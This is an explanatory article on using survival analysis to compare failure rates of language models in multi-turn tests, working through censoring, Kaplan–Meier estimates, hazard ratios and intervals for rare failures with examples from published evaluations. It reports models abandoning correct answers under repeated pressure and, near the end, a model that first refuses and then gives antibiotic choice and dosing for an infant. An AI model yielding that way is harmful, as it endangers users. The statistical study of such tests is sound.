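# Comparing failure rates across language models when conversation counts and failure counts differ

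## Failures, censored conversations and hazard rates

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after a diagnosis, and engineers use it to study how long machine parts last. Researchers who test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have applied it to conversations. A turn in a conversation is one user message and the model's reply. A model may answer a question correctly, keep that answer for four turns while the user objects, and abandon it on the fifth. An evaluator who runs hundreds of such conversations with each model can record whether the model failed in each one and, if so, at which turn it first failed.

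Comparing two models fairly from those records takes some care. One model often has many more conversations than the other, or longer ones. A good model may fail so rarely that its failure rate is estimated from only a dozen failures. And a large share of conversations usually end without a failure, so the evaluator knows only that the model had not failed by then. Statisticians developed survival analysis to handle this last problem, and its terms apply to conversations almost unchanged.

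### What counts as a failure

A failure is the first turn at which a model does what the test counts as wrong, so each conversation has at most one. Tests differ considerably in what they count. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) starts with questions that a model has answered correctly, then sends it up to eight follow-up messages meant to make it change its answer. The failure is the first round at which the model departs from its correct answer. The study discards conversations with a wrong first answer because they have no correct answer to depart from. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for a larger reward. At each of 20 steps the model either waits or takes the smaller reward, and taking it is the failure.

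A test's horizon is the last turn at which it checks for a failure. Li and colleagues used a horizon of eight turns, and Bogdanov and colleagues used one of 20 steps.

*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition in full. The paper trains models that accept both images and text to stay safe over long conversations. Its test set contains 3,227 dialogues of one to ten turns, which start harmlessly and introduce a risk later. A separate language model scores the safety of every reply from −3 to 3. Failure is the first turn that scores below 2, the horizon is ten turns, and a dialogue with no such turn is right-censored.

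A survival figure means little unless the reader knows what counts as a failure. The scoring instructions give 0 to a bare refusal and 2 to a correct refusal that lectures the user. With the threshold at 2, a curt "no" to a dangerous request therefore counts as a failure, as does a reply that explains how to carry out an attack. With the threshold at 0, only replies with some harmful content fail, and Hu and colleagues estimated that their trained model gets through ten turns without a failure in 80% of dialogues. The estimate falls to 71% at a threshold of 2 and 42% at 3. The untrained model stayed below 10% throughout, so the trained model did better at every threshold.

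A right-censored conversation is one whose observation ended before any failure, so the failure, if there is one, comes after the last recorded turn. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, lists three ways this happens with patients: the study closes before the patient has relapsed or died, the patient drops out of contact, or a different event makes further observation impossible. Similarly, a conversation is censored when it reaches the horizon, the user leaves, or the software crashes partway through. In each case the record contains some number of turns without a failure, and the analysis should use all of those turns as evidence and no others.

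### Ten conversations by hand

Suppose an evaluator runs ten conversations of up to eight turns each. The model fails in four of them: once at turn 2, twice at turn 4 and once at turn 7. Two users leave before any failure, one after turn 3 and the other after turn 5. The remaining four conversations complete all eight turns without a failure.

The at-risk set at a given turn consists of the conversations that are still under observation and have no failure when the turn begins. The hazard at turn t, written h(t), is the probability of failing at that turn for a conversation in the at-risk set. The evaluator estimates it by dividing the number of failures at the turn, d(t), by the number at risk, n(t):

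h(t) = d(t) / n(t)

The hazard is a probability between 0 and 1 when time is measured in discrete steps, such as turns, and a rate when time is continuous. *Survival prediction models* (2022) makes this distinction when introducing the discrete-time hazard.

Survival, S(t), is the probability of no failure up to and including turn t. To get past turn 3 a conversation has to get past turn 1, then turn 2, then turn 3, and so the probabilities multiply:

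S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Putting the estimated hazards into this product gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Its values for the ten conversations are as follows.

| Turn | At risk | Failures | Hazard | Survival | Users leaving afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0 |
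| 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.675 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.675 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.675 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.540 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.540 | – |

Survival to turn 8 is 54%, so the estimated share of conversations that fail by turn 8 is 46%.

An evaluator who doesn't account for censoring could treat the two users who left in three ways. Counting them as successes gives four failures in ten, or 40%. Dropping them gives four in eight, or 50%, but discards eight turns of evidence in which the model did not fail. Counting them as failures gives six in ten, or 60%. The failure rate for the same ten conversations therefore depends on a choice that papers sometimes mention only in a footnote.

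The two extremes are useful as bounds. Had both users stayed to turn 8, there would have been four, five or six failures, and the data can't narrow that range without an assumption. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that those who left would have fared like those who stayed. The estimated chance of failing by turn 8 is 1 − 0.54/0.90, or 40%, for conversations intact after turn 3, and 1 − 0.54/0.675, or 20%, for those intact after turn 5. Adding 0.4 and 0.2 to the four observed failures gives 4.6 out of ten, which matches the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 46%.

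Late failures lower the curve more than early ones here. The single failure at turn 2 lowers it by 10 percentage points, while the one at turn 7 lowers it by 13.5 because only five conversations remained. Clark and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the right-hand end of a survival curve is often too uncertain to interpret, and they suggest ending the plot before the data run out.

The at-risk column of the same table adds up to 57 turns, so four failures give a hazard of 7.0% per turn. This calculation assumes the same hazard at every turn. The assumption makes little difference here, because a constant hazard of 7.0% over eight turns would mean 44% of conversations failing, which is close to the Kaplan–Meier figure.

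The other summary is the restricted mean survival time, the average number of failure-free turns up to a stated horizon. Adding up the survival column gives 5.9 turns out of a possible eight. The average needs a horizon because four conversations were still going at turn 8 and might fail at any later turn, so the unrestricted average can't be calculated. *Estimation of Heterogeneous Restricted Mean Survival Time Using Random Forest* (2021) describes this problem for censored data in general. Textbooks usually define the quantity as the area under the survival curve, and Bogdanov and colleagues do too. For the ten conversations that area is 6.4, higher than 5.9 because it also counts the turn in which the failure happens. The two versions always differ by the share that has failed by the horizon (here 0.46), so the difference matters only when someone compares figures from different studies.

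### Stopping at the horizon and leaving early

Six of the ten conversations are censored. The calculation treats all six the same way, but they are not equally trustworthy. Four ended because the evaluator had decided beforehand to stop at turn 8. Nothing in those conversations influenced that decision, so this censoring cannot distort the estimate for turns 1 to 8, though the evaluator learns nothing from them about later turns.

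If the two users who left did so because the answers were getting worse, their conversations were closer to failure than the ones that continued, and the true rate lies nearer 60%. If they left satisfied, it may lie nearer 40%. Clark and colleagues write that the standard methods are valid only when people who drop out are as likely to have the event later as those who stay. They add that a small number of dropouts is unlikely to affect the results much, but two out of ten is not a small number.

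No one abandons the dialogues in Hu and colleagues' study, but they vary in length, and more than half end by turn 6 although the horizon is turn 10. Those that end without a failure leave the at-risk set early. For the smaller of the two untrained models, about 82% of dialogues contain an unsafe turn, but Kaplan–Meier survival to turn 8 is only 6%, which means an estimated 94% fail by then. Much of that gap probably arises because the estimator projects failures in turns that the short dialogues never reached. Some of it may come from a different cut-off for "unsafe", since Hu and colleagues do not state which cut-off they used for the 82%.

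Whether the filling-in is right depends on the scripts. It is reassuring that their lengths were fixed in advance, so a model's bad behaviour cannot have cut a dialogue short. But the Kaplan–Meier estimate treats a script that has reached its harmful request by turn 5 as interchangeable with one that still contains only small talk.

### When one model has the longer conversations

Differences in conversation length distort a comparison of failure rates more when they are between the models. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 five-turn conversations with model A and 100 twenty-turn conversations with model B. Model A fails 40 times, on average at turn 3, and model B fails 12 times, on average at turn 10.

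| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 100 |
| Turns per conversation | 5 | 20 |
| Failures | 40 | 12 |
| Failures per conversation | 4% | 12% |
| Turns at risk | 4,920 | 1,880 |
| Failures per turn at risk | 0.81% | 0.64% |

Model A completed all five turns in 960 conversations and failed in 40, at turn 3 on average, which gives 4,800 + 120 = 4,920 turns at risk. Model B completed all 20 turns in 88 conversations and failed in 12, at turn 10 on average, which gives 1,760 + 120 = 1,880 turns at risk. A failed in 4% of its conversations and B in 12%, but A's failure rate per turn at risk is slightly higher, at 0.81% compared with 0.64% for B.

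It is tempting to call the second comparison the correct one, since it at least takes account of B's longer exposure. It is better, but it still sets an average over turns 1 to 5 beside an average over turns 1 to 20. The two are comparable only if the hazard stays level from the first turn to the last, and there is no general reason why it should. (Twelve failures are also few enough that a gap of this size could be chance.)

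Iwagami, Ishimaru and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, analyse a study of 42 leukaemia patients, half of whom received the drug mercaptopurine. They measure follow-up in person-weeks. A person-week is one patient observed for one week, much like a turn at risk. The untreated patients had 21 relapses in 182 person-weeks, or 0.115 per person-week, and the treated patients had 9 in 359, or 0.025. When Iwagami and colleagues split the follow-up at week 10, the untreated rate is 0.094 before that point and 0.186 after it, while the treated rate is nearly constant (0.026 and 0.024). If the study had stopped observing untreated patients at week 10, their overall rate would have been 0.094 instead of 0.115, with no change in the patients or the disease. The later untreated rate is based on only eight relapses, so the doubling may be partly due to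 chance.

Splitting the follow-up also gives A and B the same horizon. The evaluator cuts every conversation with B at turn 5, counts the failures up to that point, and treats the conversations that have not failed by then as censored at turn 5.

The totals in the table are not enough to do this. Twelve failures with an average turn of 10 could all have come after turn 5, or eight could have come at turn 5 and four at turn 20. So over the five turns that the two models share, B's failure rate is between 0% and 8%, against 4% for A, and the published summary doesn't show which model is better. The evaluator needs the turn of each failure. Even then, the models can't be compared over turns 6 to 20, because nobody observed A after turn 5. Any claim about A at turn 15 assumes that its hazard continues as before.

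### One number for two models

Researchers often summarize a comparison with a hazard ratio, which is one model's hazard divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For A and B, the crude ratio is 0.81/0.64, or about 1.3, and all the objections just raised apply to it.

A lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues use as an example shows what the hazard ratio can add to a count of failures. Of 86 patients who had radiotherapy alone, 70 relapsed (81%). Of 78 who also had chemotherapy, 54 relapsed (69%). The ratio of these proportions is 0.85, a modest benefit. But the median time to relapse was 402 days with chemotherapy and 232 days without, and the proportions don't reflect this delay. To account for it, Clark and colleagues calculate how many relapses each group would have had if the two hazards were equal, by dividing the relapses at each time between the groups in proportion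 to the patients still at risk. Over the whole trial, this gives 70.6 expected relapses with chemotherapy and 53.4 without. The hazard ratio is then (54/70.6) / (70/53.4), or 0.58, which means that at any given time, a patient still in remission had about 42% less risk of relapse with chemotherapy than without.

The phrase "at any given time" relies on the strong assumption that the hazard ratio is the same early and late. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (2025) argues that this rarely holds, even when a treatment works equally well in every subgroup, because the hazard at a late time concerns only those who have survived until then, and the survivors in the two groups grow less alike over time.

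The same thing should happen with language models. Suppose a weak model and a strong one face the same questions under the same pressure. The weak model fails on the hard questions in the first few turns, and those conversations leave its at-risk set. By turn 6, its remaining conversations are mostly about easy questions, while the strong model's still include hard ones. The weak model's hazard may then drop to the strong model's level or below, even though the weak model has become no more robust. Iwagami and colleagues give the same warning about their ratio for the period after week 10, which covers only patients who had not relapsed by then.

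Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, propose designing and analysing trials around the restricted mean when a constant hazard ratio is doubtful. The difference between two restricted means is the area between the two survival curves up to the horizon, a formula given in *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs* (2026). For two language models, this is the average number of extra failure-free turns out of eight. It doesn't require a constant hazard ratio, and because both curves start with all the conversations, it avoids comparing only those that lasted to a later turn. It does require a horizon that both models' conversations reach. For most comparisons of models, it seems safer as the main figure, with the turn-by-turn hazards beside it to show when failures occur.

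Some studies report a third quantity, the odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a hazard ratio. Bogdanov and colleagues, for example, estimate the hazard at each step by logistic regression, and comparing two models in such a regression gives an odds ratio. The odds are the probability of failing divided by the probability of not failing. When failures are rare, the odds ratio and the hazard ratio are nearly equal. Hazards of 2% and 1% have a hazard ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.02. At hazards of 60% and 30%, the hazard ratio is still 2, but the odds ratio is 3.5.

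## Fifteen failures against 4,545: eight models in a delayed-reward test

Bogdanov and colleagues gave eight language models their 20-step marshmallow test and recorded between 15 and 4,545 failures per model. A model earned one point for claiming the small reward and two for waiting until the end. Each run, which they call a trajectory, corresponds to a conversation.

The researchers varied four parts of the set-up. They told the model that it was a child, an adult or a senior, or gave no age. They told it that it craved sweets, liked them or felt neutral about them, or left this out. In half of the conditions the model could see what the other agents in its group had chosen, and in half it had to ask itself questions before deciding, which was otherwise optional. This made 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 conditions, and every model went through all of them. Together the eight models produced 84,540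 trajectories, of which 14,025 ended in failure.

For each failure, Bogdanov and colleagues took the reasoning the model wrote just before claiming the reward. Another language model sorted 13,780 of these texts into seven categories, such as impulse, fatigue, and weighing costs against benefits. The other 245 fit no category, and the paper's counts per model exclude them.

| Model | Labelled failures | Failures per condition | Relative standard error |
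|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 0.2 | 26% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 267 | 4.2 | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 934 | 14.6 | 3.3% |
| Devstral-Small-2505 | 1,183 | 18.5 | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,363 | 21.3 | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,123 | 33.2 | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 3,350 | 52.3 | 1.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4,545 | 71.0 | 1.5% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published counts. Developers have since replaced all eight models with newer ones, so the counts are useful for illustrating the method rather than for ranking the models.

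### The missing denominators

Calculating a model's failure rate requires its number of trajectories as well as its number of failures, and neither the paper nor its appendices give the number of trajectories for each model. If the 84,540 trajectories were split equally among the eight models, each would have about 10,568.

There is some reason to doubt an equal split. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) describes the same test on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite alone, also in 64 conditions. It reports 19,200 trajectories, of which 15 were invalid and 14,566 lasted to the end. That leaves 4,619 failures, only 74 more than the 4,545 labelled failures for Gemini in the eight-model study, and some of that study's 245 unlabelled failures must also belong to Gemini. The eight-model study also reports 15 invalid trajectories.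 The Gemini trajectories in the two studies are probably the same, though the papers do not confirm it.

If so, Gemini failed in 24% of its trajectories. With an equal share of 10,568 trajectories, it would have failed in 43%. The paper doesn't report how many trajectories Gemini had, and this omission leaves its failure rate uncertain by almost a factor of two, far more than chance variation in 4,545 failures could.

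### Why the number of failures sets the precision

Suppose an evaluator repeats a test many times with the same model and the same number of conversations, and that failures are rare and independent of each other. The number of failures then varies from one repetition to the next approximately as a Poisson count, the standard distribution for rare events. A Poisson count with an average of d has a standard deviation of √d. Dividing the count by the n conversations gives the failure rate, d/n, and its standard error, √d/n. The relative standard error is the second divided by the first:

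(√d / n) / (d / n) = 1 / √d

The relative standard error of a low failure rate depends almost entirely on the number of failures. Fifteen failures in 10,568 conversations is a rate of 0.14%, and fifteen in 1,000 is a rate of 1.5%, but both rates have a relative standard error of 26%. More conversations reduce this error only because they produce more failures. To halve the error for GPT-4o-mini, an evaluator would need 60 failures, four times as many, which would take about 42,000 conversations at a rate of 0.14%.

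A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so with 4,545 failures, Gemini's rate is known to within about 3% of its value if the denominator is known. The formula 1/√d slightly overstates the error when failures are common. The exact relative standard error is √(1 − p) / √d, where p is the failure rate. At Gemini's rate of 24%, this lowers the relative standard error from 1.5% to 1.3%.

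Public health agencies have used this formula for decades, because they publish death rates for small groups in large populations. Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues describe the rules of the US National Center for Health Statistics in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*. For data from 1989 through 2022, the center printed an asterisk in place of any rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, however large the population. Kochanek and colleagues call this limit convenient and somewhat arbitrary, and starting with the 2023 data, the center judges a rate by the width of its confidence interval instead. The Washington State Department of Health recommends a cautionary note when the relative standard error reaches 25%, which happens at 16 events or fewer. The center's old rule would have replaced GPT-4o-mini's failure rate with an asterisk, and Washington's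 would have added a cautionary note.

Kochanek and colleagues also explain how to calculate an interval when there are fewer than 100 events and the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" becomes unreliable. They take the limits from the gamma distribution, which is closely related to the Poisson. For 15 failures, the limits are 8.4 and 24.7. Dividing all three numbers by 10,568 gives a failure rate for GPT-4o-mini of 0.14%, with a 95% interval from 0.08% to 0.23%. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because a rate cannot fall below zero.

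This interval assumes that the trajectories are independent. They are repeated runs of the same few prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### What fifteen failures can support

GPT-4o-mini fails far less often than Gemini, and the gaps in the published data don't change this conclusion. To match Gemini's lower possible rate of 24%, GPT-4o-mini would need to have failed 15 times in only 62 trajectories, fewer than one per condition. Even if all 245 unlabelled failures belonged to GPT-4o-mini, it would have 260 failures, a rate of 2.5% if it had an equal share of the trajectories.

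The comparison with Claude-3-Haiku is less secure. If the two models had the same number of trajectories, Claude failed 18 times as often, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 30. The interval is wide almost entirely because GPT-4o-mini had only 15 failures, compared with Claude's 267. A few dozen unlabelled failures would change the 18-fold ratio considerably, but GPT-4o-mini probably has none or one, because only 1.7% of all failures went unlabelled.

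Claims about when GPT-4o-mini fails need separate consideration. Bogdanov and colleagues group the models by how their hazard changes over the 20 steps. They describe Gemini and DeepSeek as failing early, Llama and Devstral as failing both early and late, and GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3-Haiku as having a near-flat hazard. In an appendix, they add that GPT-4o-mini has occasional late spikes under certain personas.

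Fifteen failures over 20 steps is an average of 0.75 per step. Even if the hazard were constant, about nine of the 20 steps would have no failures and several would have two or more, so the estimated hazard would look uneven. A rising hazard would be hard to distinguish from this. If the true hazard doubled after step 10, on average ten of the 15 failures would come in the second half. An evaluator comparing the two halves would need at least 12 of the 15 failures in one of them to reject a constant hazard at the usual 5% level, which would happen only about one time in five. With Claude's 267 failures, the same test would detect the doubling almost every time.

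GPT-4o-mini's survival curve looks flat because the model rarely fails. If its failure rate is 0.14%, the curve falls from 100% to 99.86%, and on a plot that runs from 0 to 100% it would look flat whether the failures came at step 1, at step 19 or evenly in between. The hazard is low, but 15 failures are too few to show whether it is also "near-flat", meaning roughly constant from step to step.

Some problems with these groups would remain even with more failures. The paper's main table puts Qwen3-235B with the near-flat models, but an appendix gives it as an example of a model that fails mostly in the first two or three minutes. Qwen has 934 failures, enough to tell those two shapes apart, so the inconsistency is probably there because the paper states no numerical rule for assigning a model to a group.

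Fifteen failures are also too few to show how the 64 conditions affect GPT-4o-mini. At least 49 of the conditions had no labelled failure. If the trajectories were split equally, each condition had about 165, and zero failures in 165 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.8%, about 13 times the model's overall rate. Even comparing two halves of the data gives weak evidence. If ten failures came when self-questioning was compulsory and five when it was optional, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 30% of the time.

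The paper estimates the effects of the conditions from one regression over all eight models together. The child persona multiplies the odds of failing at a given step by 8.65 compared with the adult persona. Gemini and DeepSeek account for 57% of the labelled failures and GPT-4o-mini for 0.1%, so GPT-4o-mini's behaviour barely affects the estimate. This matters because the personas apparently affect some models more than others. In the Gemini study, Manakina and colleagues estimated the same odds ratio at 66. They also found that hiding the other agents' choices lowered the odds of failing by 22%, while the eight-model regression shows no clear effect.

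The shortage of failures also affects the breakdown by reason. Bogdanov and colleagues write that weighing costs against benefits is the dominant reason in three models, accounting for 71.9% of failures in Claude-3-Haiku, 69.9% in Qwen and 60.0% in GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o-mini figure is nine failures out of 15, and its exact 95% interval runs from 32% to 84%, which includes the 34% share for all models combined. Claude's interval is narrower, from 66% to 77%, so the claim holds for Claude.

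### Zero self-contradictions in fifteen

Bogdanov and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning before each failure contradicted itself, for example by recommending both waiting and claiming the reward. They found contradictions in 4.6% of Devstral's failures, the highest rate, and in 0.0% of GPT-4o-mini's. They present low contradiction rates as typical of the reliable models.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% does not establish a count of exactly zero unless the reader also knows the denominator and the rounding. Here the denominator is in the table. One contradiction in 15 would be 6.7%, so 0.0% can only mean none. (In Gemini's 4,545 failures, two contradictions would also have rounded to 0.0%.)

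The next step is to find which true rates are compatible with zero in 15. If each failure has a probability p of containing a contradiction, the probability of seeing none in n failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 15 this gives 18%. If GPT-4o-mini's reasoning contradicted itself in 18% of its failures, an evaluator would still see no contradictions in 15 failures 5% of the time.

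GPT-4o-mini, supposedly the most consistent model, showed no contradictions in 15 failures. If it had the 4.6% contradiction rate of Devstral, the least consistent model, the probability of that result would still be 0.954¹⁵, or 49%. At the rate for all models together, about 1.25%, the probability would be about 83%.

To rule out Devstral's rate with 95% confidence, GPT-4o-mini would need 64 failures without a contradiction. At a failure rate of 0.14%, that would take about 45,000 trajectories. Any statistic calculated only over failures has this drawback, because more reliable models provide less evidence about how they fail.

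For larger samples, the upper limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests that try to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers, the upper limit is 0.57% after 520 prompts and 0.14% after 2,100. The paper also calculates that a model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers in a test of 313 prompts. It takes about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

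*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the side effects of medical treatments, recommends the rule of three only for samples above 30. With a sample of 15, the rule gives an upper limit of 20% instead of 18%. This error is small but easy to avoid, since the exact formula fits in a spreadsheet cell. The exact formula also works at other confidence levels, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* stresses as an advantage for early clinical trials. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99% upper limit of 26% for GPT-4o-mini.

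A zero count in a small sample can be useful if researchers decide beforehand what rate is acceptable. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) sets a tolerance of 20% for false alarms from an automated evaluator. It finds none in 20 components and calculates an upper limit of 13.9%, which is within the tolerance. GPT-4o-mini's upper limit of 18% would also meet a 20% tolerance. But the other seven models have contradiction rates between 0.4% and 4.6%, so a limit of 18% does not distinguish GPT-4o-mini from any of them.

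### Which interval to use

Many evaluation papers calculate the interval for a rate p from n observations with the normal approximation:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. For zero in 15, p and the square root are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which implies complete certainty from only 15 observations.

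Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators with fewer than a few hundred data points should stop using the central limit theorem (CLT) to calculate confidence intervals. On a tool-use test with 20 questions, some models' CLT intervals have zero width and others extend above 100%. They also drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 test results for each rate at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. A 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. CLT intervals contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data, also fell short. This is expected with a zero count, because resampling 15 zeros produces only zeros.

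They compared three alternatives. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every rate that an exact test would not reject. Its upper limit is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 2.5% probability, and its lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would. The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate, so it still has width when the observed count is zero. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior that treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s events in n observations, the distribution for the rate becomes Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval is its middle 95%.

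Applied to GPT-4o-mini, the four methods give the following two-sided 95% intervals (arithmetic, with an assumed 10,568 trajectories in the last column).

| Method | Contradictions: 0 of 15 | Failures: 15 of 10,568 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0–0% | 0.07–0.21% |
| Wilson | 0–20.4% | 0.09–0.23% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0–21.8% | 0.08–0.23% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.2–20.6% | 0.09–0.23% |

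The Clopper–Pearson limit is 21.8% here, not 18%, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for the upper tail. Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so they tend to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals. For a safety claim, the wider interval is arguably better, since an upper limit that is too low does more harm than one that is too high. In this example the choice among the three hardly matters.

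Bowyer and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the normal approximation works well when its assumptions hold. They agree, but reply that an evaluator can seldom know in advance whether a sample is large enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to calculate and no worse in large samples. The second objection is that a Bayesian interval depends on the prior. They used a uniform prior so that the data would determine the result, and found that the Bayesian interval generally did at least as well as the normal approximation, even when the true rates were mostly high or mostly low.

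The second objection is stronger when there are zero contradictions in 15 failures. A uniform prior treats a contradiction rate of 90% as just as likely as 1%, which is hard to believe when seven other models are all below 5%. A prior based on those models would give a much lower upper limit. But that limit would come mostly from the other models, so readers would learn little from it about GPT-4o-mini's own failures.

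The sample size in the paper's title, a few hundred, can also mislead when failures are rare. GPT-4o-mini probably had thousands of trajectories, yet the normal approximation puts the whole interval for its failure rate slightly too low. Kochanek and colleagues' threshold of 100 events is the better guide here because it counts failures.

Readers need the counts whichever interval an evaluator chooses. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, reports both. It found three safety failures in 90 cases for Claude, a rate of 3.33% with an exact interval from 0.69% to 9.43%. Another comparison found six failures in 72 cases with one prompting method and one in 72 with another. The paper gives the difference as 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7, and describes the result as grounds for further study, not as an effect.

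### A failure rate of 16.6% or 17.6%

Two of the overall figures in the eight-model study do not match the counts beside them. Bogdanov and colleagues write that 14,025 of the 84,540 trajectories, or 17.6%, ended in a failure, but 14,025 / 84,540 is 16.6%. A rate of 17.6% would need about 850 more failures.

The two figures probably differ because they are averaged differently. Suppose a model fails in 30 of 300 trajectories in one condition and in 50 of 100 in another. The pooled rate is 80/400, or 20%. The average of the two conditions' rates, 10% and 50%, is 30%. Both are correct, but the pooled rate weights each trajectory equally, while the average weights each condition equally.

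An appendix supports this reading. It reports the share of trajectories that lasted to the end as a mean across cells, where a cell is one model in one condition. The mean was 82.72% when the agents could see each other and 82.18% when they could not. These two figures average to 82.45%, which exactly matches the paper's overall figure, and subtracting that from 100% gives 17.55%.

This would also mean that the cells had unequal numbers of trajectories, since with equal numbers the two averages are the same. If Gemini had 19,200 trajectories and failed in 24.1% of them, as in the Gemini study, the other seven models had 65,340 and failed in 14.4%. If those seven had equal numbers, with equal numbers per condition, the average over cells would be (24.1 + 7 × 14.4) / 8, or 15.6%, which is below the pooled rate. To reach 17.6%, some models or conditions with high failure rates must have had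 fewer trajectories than the rest. The equal split of 10,568 trajectories per model is therefore only an illustration, and the rates calculated from it could be well off for any single model.

The average over conditions is usually better for comparing models. A pooled rate depends on how many trajectories the evaluator ran in each condition, so a model with extra runs in the child persona would look worse even if it behaved no differently. But the average gives a condition with 20 trajectories as much weight as one with 300, so it is less precise than the total number of failures suggests. A paper can avoid the problem by reporting both figures and labeling them.

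### A median of 17 steps

The paper also gives a median time to failure of 17.0 steps and a restricted mean survival time of 16.47. According to the text, the median is for the trajectories that fail.

It cannot be the median for all trajectories, because the median survival time is the first step at which the survival curve reaches 50% or less, and this curve never falls below 82%. The data show only that the median, if there is one, lies beyond step 20.

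It does not fit as the median among failures either. With a horizon of 20 steps, if half of the failures came at step 17 or later, each of these would lose at most three steps and each of the others at most 20. The average loss per failure would then be at most 11.5 steps. Since 17.55% of trajectories fail, the restricted mean would be at least 20 − 0.1755 × 11.5, or 18.0 steps. With a horizon of 19, which Manakina and colleagues use, the same calculation gives at least 17.2. The reported restricted mean, 16.47, is lower than both.

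The restricted mean is plausible only if the horizon is 19 steps, not 20. With 20 steps, each failure would have to lose 20.1 steps on average, which is impossible. With 19, the average loss is 14.4 steps, so the average failure comes at about step 5. This is consistent with the paper's report that 6.2% of trajectories, about a third of all failures, fail at the first decision.

The same problem is easier to see in the Gemini study. Manakina and colleagues report that 12.5% of trajectories fail at the first decision and 24.1% fail in total. More than half of the failures therefore come at the first decision, which makes that the median, but they report a median of 14.8 steps.

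An appendix to the eight-model study gives the median as 16.9785, but a median of whole steps can only be a whole number or end in .5. The figure is probably an average of the medians from separate cells, with trajectories that never failed counted as failing at the last step. If so, it does not describe when models fail. A cell in which most trajectories last to the end would have a median of 19, and the few cells with many early failures would pull the average down to about 17.

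A correctly calculated median among failures would still be a poor basis for comparing models, because it leaves out every trajectory without a failure. A model that fails in 0.1% of trajectories can have the same median as one that fails in 40%. McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) show the effect of a similar omission in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* They gave language models up to ten turns to diagnose a fault in a simulated espresso machine. The event here is a correct diagnosis, so fewer turns are better. A run that reaches the tenth turn without one is right-censored, which is why they chose the restricted mean. When they left out the censored runs, the difference between Claude 4.5 Haiku and the much slower Nemotron 120B was no longer statistically significant.

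## Models that enter the comparison with different conversations: a medical safety test

Leaving out conversations that never fail distorts a comparison of models, and leaving out those that fail at once can too. Many studies deliberately leave out the immediate failures because they measure how often a model abandons a good first answer. Li and colleagues apply this filter to factual questions. A recent medical safety test also applies it, and its published counts are enough to check the filter's effect.

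Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested whether language models keep refusing to help people who plan to medicate themselves for a serious illness. The test has 500 scenarios, 50 for each of ten kinds of illness, such as dental abscesses and infant fever. A language model drafted the scenarios, and two physicians reviewed all of them. In the first message, the user describes the symptoms, announces a plan to self-treat and asks for a medicine. Two follow-up messages repeat the request in another form, for example as a question about what doctors usually prescribe. Every model received the same three messages, regardless of its replies.

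In one conversation, a parent wants to give antibiotics to a feverish eight-month-old. Llama 4 Maverick refuses. The parent then asks what a paediatrician would typically choose, and the model names an antibiotic. In the third turn, it adds how often to give the drug and for how long.

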